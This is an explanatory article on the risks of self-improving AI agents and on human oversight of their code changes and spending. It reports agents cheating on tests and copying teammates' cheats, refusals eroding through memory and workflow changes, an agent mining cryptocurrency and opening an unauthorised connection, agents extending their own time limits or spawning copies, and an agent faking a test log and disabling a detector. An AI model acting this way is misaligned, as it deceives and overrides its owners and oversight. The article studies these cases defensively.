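Real training is less regular, but IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes the same basic process. In some of its experiments, models discovered exploits by chance, received a reward and used them more. In others, the score was a poor measure of the goal, so training rewarded cheating from the start.

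Cheating can also spread through shared records, without any change to the weights. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any work to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheating, 94% cheated too.

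Rejecting the cheat didn't reliably stop it from spreading. Most agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. Cheating also carried over to new problems. With an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen none.

This could matter for self-improving systems because many of them show a model earlier programs or logs before it proposes the next edit. If a failed cheat stays in the archive, later agents might learn to try it. Vaid studied agents that shared their work but didn't rewrite themselves, and nobody has yet measured the effect in an archive like DGM's.

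### Safe behaviour lost through experience

An agent can also become less safe without gaming anything, when changes that make it better at its tasks have harmful side effects. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They tested agents that changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps used to solve a task).

In the memory experiment, a coding agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its attempts. Shao and colleagues then gave it harmful programming requests, with and without those notes. In the workflow experiment, a search ran for 20 rounds to improve how an agent running Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 model, solved ordinary programming exercises.

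| What the agent changed | Harmful requests refused, before and after | Harmful requests fulfilled, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% → 54.4% | 0.6% → 20.6% |
| Workflow | 36.3% → 5.6% | 54.4% → 83.1% |

The improved workflow produced three answers and then combined them or chose one, often the most detailed. The most detailed answer to a harmful request can also be the most dangerous, so the workflow was riskier than it looked. DGM's best agents also generated several solutions and had a model choose one, so a useful edit to a scaffold could unintentionally have the same effect.

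Changing a model's weights had a more gradual effect. Models that trained on tasks they had invented became less safe over 200 training steps, even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. An agent that learned to operate a computer stopped refusing some harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

An agent's memory can change its behaviour abruptly. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent running Qwen2.5-72B behaved consistently until about the 60th of 100 rounds, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it began to associate refunds with good ratings. Shao and colleagues used only ten test requests at each check, so the timing is imprecise.

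Tools that agents made for themselves also caused problems. In 25 two-part tests, an agent could make a tool for a harmless task and then reuse it where security mattered. Eight leading models acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. This figure alone doesn't show how much of the risk came from reuse, which would require a comparison with agents that write new code for every task.

Simple countermeasures helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

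*SEABench* (2026) criticises the 2025 experiments for comparing safety before and after self-evolution without establishing that it caused each failure. The coding agent, for example, was tested only with its own notes or with none. Any long technical text might have made it less likely to refuse, and a comparison with unrelated notes of the same length would test this. In a separate experiment, models made unsafe choices only when given handwritten histories. This is stronger evidence that memory can cause harm, but the models hadn't produced those memories themselves. *SEABench* proposes longer tests that leave the weights unchanged and trace failures to particular changes.

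*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) supports the main finding. Agents that had gathered experience only from harmless tasks were less safe when they used it in high-stakes situations, although their weights hadn't changed. The paper attributes the decline to the experience's focus on carrying out tasks. A coding benchmark gives no credit for refusing, so learning only from its scores does little to preserve refusals. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) has since added tests of misevolution in agents that expand their own memory.

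### Compute used without approval

Sakana AI reported an early case in 2024. Its AI Scientist, a system that used language models to run small experiments and write papers, could edit its own experiment code. When some experiments exceeded the time limit, it tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. In another run, its program kept launching new copies of itself until people intervened.

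A more serious case involved ROME, an agent trained by an Alibaba-affiliated team. According to the team's report, *Let It Flow* (2025), the first warning came from the cloud provider's firewall, which had detected attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, all coming from the training servers.

The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attack. But the violations returned at irregular intervals in several runs, so the team compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had redirected some of the team's graphics chips from training to mining and, in one case, opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. Its instructions didn't include these actions, and its tasks didn't require them.

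This is direct evidence that a training agent diverted compute on working infrastructure rather than in a staged safety test. The report omits how many chip-hours the mining used, how many runs it affected and whether it earned any money. The team discovered the problem through network security rather than through the measurements it used to monitor training.

### Does almost any goal favour acquiring resources?

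Some writers on AI risk see the mining as an example of an older concern. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) links it to "convergent instrumental goals", an idea that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed from 2008 onwards. More compute, money or access would probably help an agent whether it wants to prove a theorem, sell shoes or improve its own code, so it has a reason to acquire them even if it doesn't value them for their own sake.

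Under the theory of the value of computation, too, any computation that might help seems worthwhile to an agent whose goal leaves out the cost to its owner. Suppose $30 of extra chips would raise the agent's chance of success from 60% to 70%, and success is worth $100. The expected gain is $10, so the agent would decline the chips if it counted their cost but take them if it ignored it.

The argument applies only if the agent chooses actions for their effect on a goal, recognises that the resources would help, and expects to get them without a penalty that outweighs the benefit. It doesn't imply that an agent will seek unlimited resources, since a modest goal may need only a few more chips.

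*The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, a forum post, argues that ROME met these conditions because it concluded that money would be useful. But Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* says the agent made no conscious decision to go rogue, and that the mining was a side effect of reinforcement learning, in which the agent found an unwanted way to pursue a high score.

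The team's report doesn't settle the question. It calls the actions "instrumental side effects", but it gives no record of the agent planning to use the money and doesn't explain how mining would have raised the agent's score. The AI Scientist fits the narrower explanation better, because a longer time limit would have helped it finish its experiment.

Other evidence counts against a general drive for resources in current agents. Ramp's coding agents never asked for a larger budget, and no agent in RSIGym spent its full allowance. An agent that sought resources for almost any goal should have used these permitted opportunities more often. But Ramp's agents approved most extra spending when asked, and neither experiment tested whether an agent would take resources without permission. The results also don't rule out such a drive in future systems that plan further ahead.

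Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by checking what an agent does after taking resources. An agent that is narrowly over-optimising for a score should stop taking resources once they no longer help with that score. An agent following a more general strategy would save resources for later or use them on unrelated tasks. The ROME report contains no such test. The owner of the chips suffers the same immediate loss under either explanation.

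### How often this happens

Nobody knows how often self-modifying agents fail in these ways during ordinary use. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, excluding tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Eighteen cases come from METR's own capability evaluations, two from anonymous companies, and 24 from public documents. METR believes most of those 24 happened in real use.

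The list covers AI agents in general, not just self-modifying ones, and it isn't a random sample. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its evaluations but included only the most interesting ones. The list doesn't rule out much more serious incidents that companies missed or didn't report. In the 44 known cases, no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs.

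*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, is a larger collection, with 3,607 reports from users. A language model labelled 24 of them as self-modification and 45 as tampering with tests. The reports are unverified, and people may be more likely to post about a dramatic failure than a minor one. The collection also does not include the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong.

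Even controlled tests give very different rates. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all its capability evaluations. All five models tried to cheat in the institute's cybersecurity tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. But *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites an audit by the US standards agency NIST that found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from one cybersecurity benchmark.

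Kouremetis's audit of 22 models found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts under normal instructions. This percentage isn't directly comparable with NIST's, which covers all logs rather than only successes. If agents make 1,000 attempts, succeed in 50 and cheat in 10 of those successes, those 10 cases are 1% of all attempts but 20% of successes. The models, instructions and detection methods also differed. NIST warns that its figures count only what its tool detected and may miss some cheating.

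*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) repeated a staged chess test in which GPT-6 Astra used a chess program in all 20 games, although the task was meant to measure the model's own ability. When Hoang defined "own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, it used the program in none of five games. The original result may therefore partly reflect an unclear rule, although the model never disclosed using the program.

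To measure how often these failures happen in real use, researchers would need a clear definition of failure, a search for failures that users didn't notice, and a count of all the sessions in which an agent could change itself or its spending. Only the companies that run these agents have the records for that count.

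## How people can keep control of changes and spending

A company that lets agents edit code and run experiments has to decide which changes to approve and how much compute to grant. Both decisions are hard because the agents make changes faster than staff can read them, and only the agents can estimate the value of the compute they request. Leaving these decisions to the agents is dangerous, since agents have faked test logs and mined cryptocurrency without authorisation.

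### Changes that nobody has time to read

Anthropic's engineers now produce eight times as much code as they used to, and the company reports that human review has become a bottleneck. With that increase, an engineer who used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' code would need the whole working day to read all of it at the same pace.

Anthropic now runs an automated Claude reviewer on every proposed code change, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. Anthropic reviewed past incidents and found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. That is useful, because the checks in place at the time had missed those bugs. But the figure covers only bugs that caused a known incident, and it doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised.

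The team behind Claude Code has gone furthest. Claude writes about 90% of that product's code, and the team wants the least human review time that doesn't raise reverts (merged changes that someone later has to undo) or incidents, according to Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*. The developer paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, describes the main steps:

1. Claude runs the tests, and a helper agent reviews the change in a fresh context, without the history of the work that produced it.
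2. Several agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each finding, and the system posts only those that survive the vote.
3. A separate security review can block the change.
4. The standard automated tests must pass.
5. A classifier reads the change and decides how many people must approve it, which can be none.

Between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, and the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. This is a good result, but the number of bad changes that got through may still have risen. For example, a team that merges 1,000 changes a month and reverts 2% of them reverts 20. If it merges twice as many and the share falls by 40%, to 1.2%, it reverts 24.

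A revert also requires somebody to notice the fault. People will quickly notice a change that crashes the program, but they may never revert one that makes an agent slightly more willing to help with a harmful request. Allocating review time to minimise reverts and incidents therefore protects best against the faults that are easiest to see.

People also understand less of the product as a whole. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that no one keeps the whole codebase in their head. It also describes a proposed change that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer that spent most of its effort on existing code. Automated review also uses compute, so review agents need a stopping rule, as other agents do.

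### Experiments that only the system can value

A request for compute is harder to review than a code change because the reviewer has only a forecast to go on. Suppose an agent asks for $50,000 to run an experiment that it estimates has a 50% chance of making training 2% cheaper. A manager can work out what a 2% saving is worth, but may have no independent way to check the 50% estimate.

The manager can check the agent's record. If the agent has made 40 such requests, each with a forecast of 50%, about 20 should have succeeded, give or take about three if the forecasts are well calibrated and the experiments are independent. If only 12 succeeded, the agent is almost certainly too optimistic, and the manager should treat its next 50% forecast as closer to 30%. This check works only if the agent records each forecast before the experiment starts and someone else decides whether the experiment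 succeeded.

Caution is reasonable, because models in the budget experiments usually underestimated how much more their tasks would need. A manager can also release the money in stages, starting with $2,000 for a small pilot and releasing the rest only if the pilot does well. This limits the loss from a bad forecast, but it favours ideas that work at small scale, and some of those fail on production models.

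### What each safeguard protects

An evaluator that the agent can't edit keeps the agent from raising its score by changing how the score is calculated. The agent shouldn't be able to read the hidden test cases either, since it could then write code that handles only those cases. A locked evaluator can still measure the wrong thing. After METR moved its timing and scoring code out of the agents' reach, two models still found changes that exploited the exact finishing rule. Evaluators sometimes have to change, so someone other than the agent needs the authority to change them.

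Isolated test environments, or sandboxes, limit the damage untested code can do by cutting it off from the internet, passwords and live systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists code-change reviews and sandboxing during training and evaluation among its blocking measures. Sandboxes can leak, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. They are also less useful when an agent's job requires the access they remove, because each exception gives the agent a possible way out of the sandbox.

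Logs and stored versions let people find a bad change and undo it. Sakana AI's archive kept every edit, which is how the company discovered that its agent had disabled a detector. But one of its agents also wrote a false test log, so the software around the agent has to keep the logs and store them where the agent can't write. Restoring an old version can also mean losing later work. If people discover at version 40 that version 12 introduced a fault, going back to version 11 also discards versions 13 to 40. Restoring a version doesn't recover money already spent or data already sent to someone else.

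In a staged release, a new version first handles a small share of the work. The rarer a fault is, the longer this stage must last to catch it. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10,000 tasks and the company handles 100,000 tasks a day. If the new version gets 1% of them, the chance of seeing the fault on the first day is about 10%, and it takes about 30 days to reach 95%. A full release would produce about ten failures a day. A short first stage will therefore catch common faults but miss rare ones and those that appear only after an agent has accumulated a lot of experience.

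Human approval is best kept for changes where a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse, such as edits to permissions, the evaluator, the logging or the training code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) describes Anthropic's version of this as risk-based. The weak point of this approach is sorting changes by risk. If 50 of 1,000 changes are risky and the classifier misses 4% of those, two risky changes go through without human review. An agent could also split one risky change into several that each look harmless, whether deliberately or not.

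Spending limits protect the owner even when the agent's judgement is poor, if software outside the agent enforces them. They have to cover everything the agent can start. If each agent has a $100 limit and can launch ten helpers with the same limit, and each helper can launch ten more, 111 agents could spend $11,100. A limit on the shared account prevents this. But a limit doesn't ensure that the agent uses its allowance well. ROME, for example, mined cryptocurrency on chips that its owners had already assigned to training. A tight limit can also end productive work too early, which is why AISI tests some models with tens of millions of tokens.

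### One change and five approvals

Suppose an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a month proposes an edit to its own scaffold. The new version makes three attempts at each task and picks the best.

| | Current version | Proposed version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 60% | 70% |
| Tokens per task | 1 million | 3.2 million |
| Monthly cost, at $2 per million tokens | $20,000 | $64,000 |
| Average cost per solved task | $3.33 | $9.14 |

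The edit raises both capability and compute use. It adds 1,000 solved tasks a month for $44,000, or $44 each, which is far more than the average cost in the last row. An approver who looked only at the average could approve a change whose additional solved tasks cost more than they are worth.

| Question | Who decides | What they need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Is the gain real? | The owner of the evaluator | Results on unseen tasks, with both versions given equal compute |
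| Is the code sound? | An engineer responsible for the scaffold | The edit, and proof that it leaves permissions and logging alone |
| Is the agent still safe? | A safety reviewer | Its responses to harmful requests, before and after |
| Is the gain worth the money? | The budget holder | The $44 per extra solved task |
| Can it handle all the work? | The person in charge of releases | Results from a first stage with 5% of tasks |

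The answer to the first question may change the answer to the fourth. If the current version solves 68% of tasks with a limit of 3.2 million tokens per task, the edit itself adds only 2 points, and the company could get most of the gain by raising the token limit. Confirming those 2 points would take about 1,950 tasks, each run on both versions, if the versions' results differ on 10% of them.

The safety check is useful even for such an ordinary edit. In the misevolution experiments, a similar workflow, which combined several answers or chose one, made an agent much more likely to fulfil harmful programming requests.

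The first stage would cost $22,200 for the month, within a limit of $25,000. If the engineer then approved a full release but nobody raised the limit, the agent would run out of money after about 3,900 tasks. This would be annoying, but the arrangement should fail this way, because approving the code doesn't automatically approve the spending. In a small company, one person may make all five decisions. The agent can prepare the figures, but it shouldn't approve its own request.

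### Claude reviewing Claude

All the AI reviewers in the Claude Code process are Claude models. The developer paddo calls the process good but objects to this, with some evidence. In paddo's own logs, another model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them.

That is 57%, but the comparison lacks a control. A second review by Claude might also have found some of those bugs, since a model can miss a fault on one attempt and find it on the next. The logs come from one developer, who may have asked for a second opinion mainly on difficult changes. In a fair test, a fresh copy of Claude and a different model would review the same changes, and people would check what each found.

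It is still reasonable to worry that AI reviewers will miss the same bugs. Suppose a set of changes contains 90 bugs and each reviewer catches a third of the bugs it is given. The first reviewer leaves 60. A second reviewer whose mistakes are independent of the first's would leave 40, but one that misses the same bugs would still leave 60, however many times it ran. Two copies of one model would probably leave between 40 and 60. Models from different companies may also share some weaknesses, because they learn from much of the same public text and code.

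Shared blind spots matter more when a model helps to build its successor. AISI notes that as AI systems take over more of the development work, each generation has more influence on the next. Suppose each generation introduces ten subtle faults into the next one's training data or code, and its reviewers find nine. After five generations, five faults will have gone unnoticed. If one of them weakens the next model's ability to recognise that kind of fault, later reviewers will miss more.

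Capable models could also break this chain, because a better reviewer can find faults that earlier ones missed. Anthropic's look back at old incidents is a small example, as is the project in which Claude agents reduced bad behaviour in small models by more than the best human ideas did. On this view, a company that refused to let AI check AI would have only human reviewers, who can't read everything. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger depends on whether reviewers improve faster than the faults become harder to see.

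Anthropic's confidence varies in the same way. It concludes in its risk report that safeguards are "likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from known misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that developers didn't intend. It considers them only "somewhat likely" to prevent such harm from unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, although it thinks a severe case of this is very unlikely to exist. The report also includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment. This review can catch errors in the argument, but it is weak evidence on whether Claude itself has a hidden fault.

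People can also monitor what agents do, which doesn't depend on reading their code. AISI explains in its December 2026 primer on monitorability that monitoring can detect mistakes or unauthorised actions and then trigger automatic safeguards or human review. It also warns that many of the techniques are new, that nobody understands their limits well, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

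### Company thresholds for automated research

The safeguards above apply to individual changes. Companies also set thresholds for how much AI can speed up their research before the whole operation needs stronger protection.

Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the threshold in Anthropic's policy can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress relative to the baseline rate. The doubling counts only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend, if it continues, seems likely to accelerate progress even more.

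The second route compares the current pace with both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. If these were 10 and 13 points a year on some index, a pace of 22 points a year would be more than double the first but less than double the second.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind set different thresholds in the frameworks they published in 2025, which both companies may have revised since. A model reached OpenAI's lower threshold, "High", if it helped researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. The upper threshold, "Critical", required either a superhuman research agent or a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Google DeepMind had one threshold for AI that had substantially accelerated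 AI progress beyond historical rates, and another for AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost.

The same facts could therefore meet one company's threshold but not another's. A company whose models improve about twice as fast as before, largely because of AI, might meet Anthropic's second condition. It would fall far short of OpenAI's fivefold standard, and whether it met Google DeepMind's would depend on what counts as "substantially". The baselines also cover different periods, so the same multiple isn't equivalent across companies.

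### A threshold met by forecast

In November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its sale of shares that it had met its threshold. It based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before, the company had said in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the system card assesses a single model and the filing assesses the direction of the company's research.

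Benchmark scores measure the results of research already done, so a company that waits for them instead of acting on a forecast may act too late. Anthropic has acknowledged that in the past it didn't identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Zinner notes that Anthropic's filing doesn't identify the future models or give the size and timing of the expected acceleration.

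Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to record all critical development activity, which it calls "eyes on everything", and to use AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. It also plans more security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and risk reports with outside review. The policy's recommendations for the whole industry go further, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

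### METR's judgement on the July models

METR's review of the August risk report covers the models that Anthropic had on July 15, 2026. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

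By November, METR's Ajeya Cotra had concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Cotra bases this on METR's later assessment, which put the acceleration at about 1.9 times. Cotra's conclusion doesn't contradict the earlier judgement, because three months of rapid progress separate the two.

A company can also reach the right conclusion on poor evidence. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report, it agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. But it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report, in which Anthropic counted one missing survey answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR based its view mainly on evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own evaluations.

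Outside review also depends on the company's consent. METR separately reviewed the section on misalignment in the same August report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication of that review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic used neither right and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They based that review on the internal report alone. In the larger assessment of acceleration, however, Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered its best evidence.

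Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of such risk reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he credits Anthropic with revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it had no obligation to publish. However, a company can stop publishing these reports at any time if the law doesn't require them.

### What AISI asks for and what the law requires

AISI's primer of November 30, 2026 describes actions developers could take and evidence that would help governments and the public keep track of automated research. Its main concern is that faster progress could outpace efforts to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards, and lead sooner to abilities that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

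AISI's primer, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), doesn't mandate requirements. The institute wants to help the industry develop best practice that could later inform formal standards. It also observed that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage them. Self-improving systems are an obvious example, since a model can change training code long before any customer uses the result.

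Existing law covers part of this. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents and summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. This last duty is the most relevant here, because research agents work mostly inside the company.

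Neither law requires a person to approve each change that a model makes to training code or to its own scaffold. Both use training compute to help classify models. The European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's definition of a frontier model starts at 10²⁶. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had used less than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year. Some very capable models could therefore fall outside California's definition, although a developer that has trained even one larger model remains subject to parts of the law. Self-improving systems are meant to improve algorithms, and better algorithms allow more capable models to stay below the threshold.

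### Whether a slowdown could work

In June 2026, Anthropic called for a global mechanism for pausing AI development, according to *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (Stan, 2026). Fortune (2026) noted that the company was urging an industry-wide pause while preparing to sell shares to the public. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted the company's doubled pace of development with its chief executive's calls to slow down.

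The usual defence for not pausing is that a pause by one company achieves little. If the leading company is four months ahead and stops for a year, its closest rival, continuing at the same pace, catches up after four months and is ahead for the other eight. The pause delays the most advanced AI in the world by at most four months, and the company that cared enough to stop loses its influence over what happens next.

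This argument has two weaknesses. Companies learn from one another's papers, products and former staff, so the rival might slow down without a leader to follow. The leader could also use the four months to test its safeguards. But neither point makes a one-sided pause a lasting solution, and the argument gives every company the same reason to continue, so supporters want a slowdown that each participant can verify.

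Verification is difficult because a slowdown has to limit something that outsiders can measure. They could perhaps estimate the size of a training run from a data centre's chips and electricity use. But if progress comes mainly from better algorithms, limiting the largest runs might not slow it much. A limit on the share of compute used for capabilities research, such as the 15% that Larsen and Dean examined, would target that research more directly. But inspectors would need to know what each chip was being used for, and the line between safety and capabilities research is often unclear. Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of this division.

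People also disagree on whether a slowdown is desirable. In interviews reported by the newsletter The Attack Surface, 20 of 25 researchers at AI companies and universities ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees weren't a random sample of the field. Mowshowitz thinks the companies could stop or be stopped, and supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the evidence missing from METR's report. *RSI Is the New AGI* describes an AI community split between people who want drastic measures and people who warn that unrealistic fears will undermine the good that AI can do.

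The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, takes a position between these. Its paper *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* criticises "pacing", a popular term for a managed slowdown, as vague enough to cover many different policies, and warns that slowing down could delay economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases. But IFP takes the risks of automated research seriously, and also fears that a political backlash might produce badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

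Part of the disagreement is about when to act. Toner and colleagues conclude that it may be difficult to detect an extreme "intelligence explosion" in advance or to rule one out, because people with opposing views can each interpret new evidence as fitting their expectations. A government could therefore act too late if it waits for clear proof, or give up large benefits unnecessarily if it acts on an early warning. Toner and colleagues recommend collecting indicators of automated research more systematically and designing transparency measures to make them available. Those records would be useful whether a government waits or acts early, and inspectors would need many of them to verify a slowdown.
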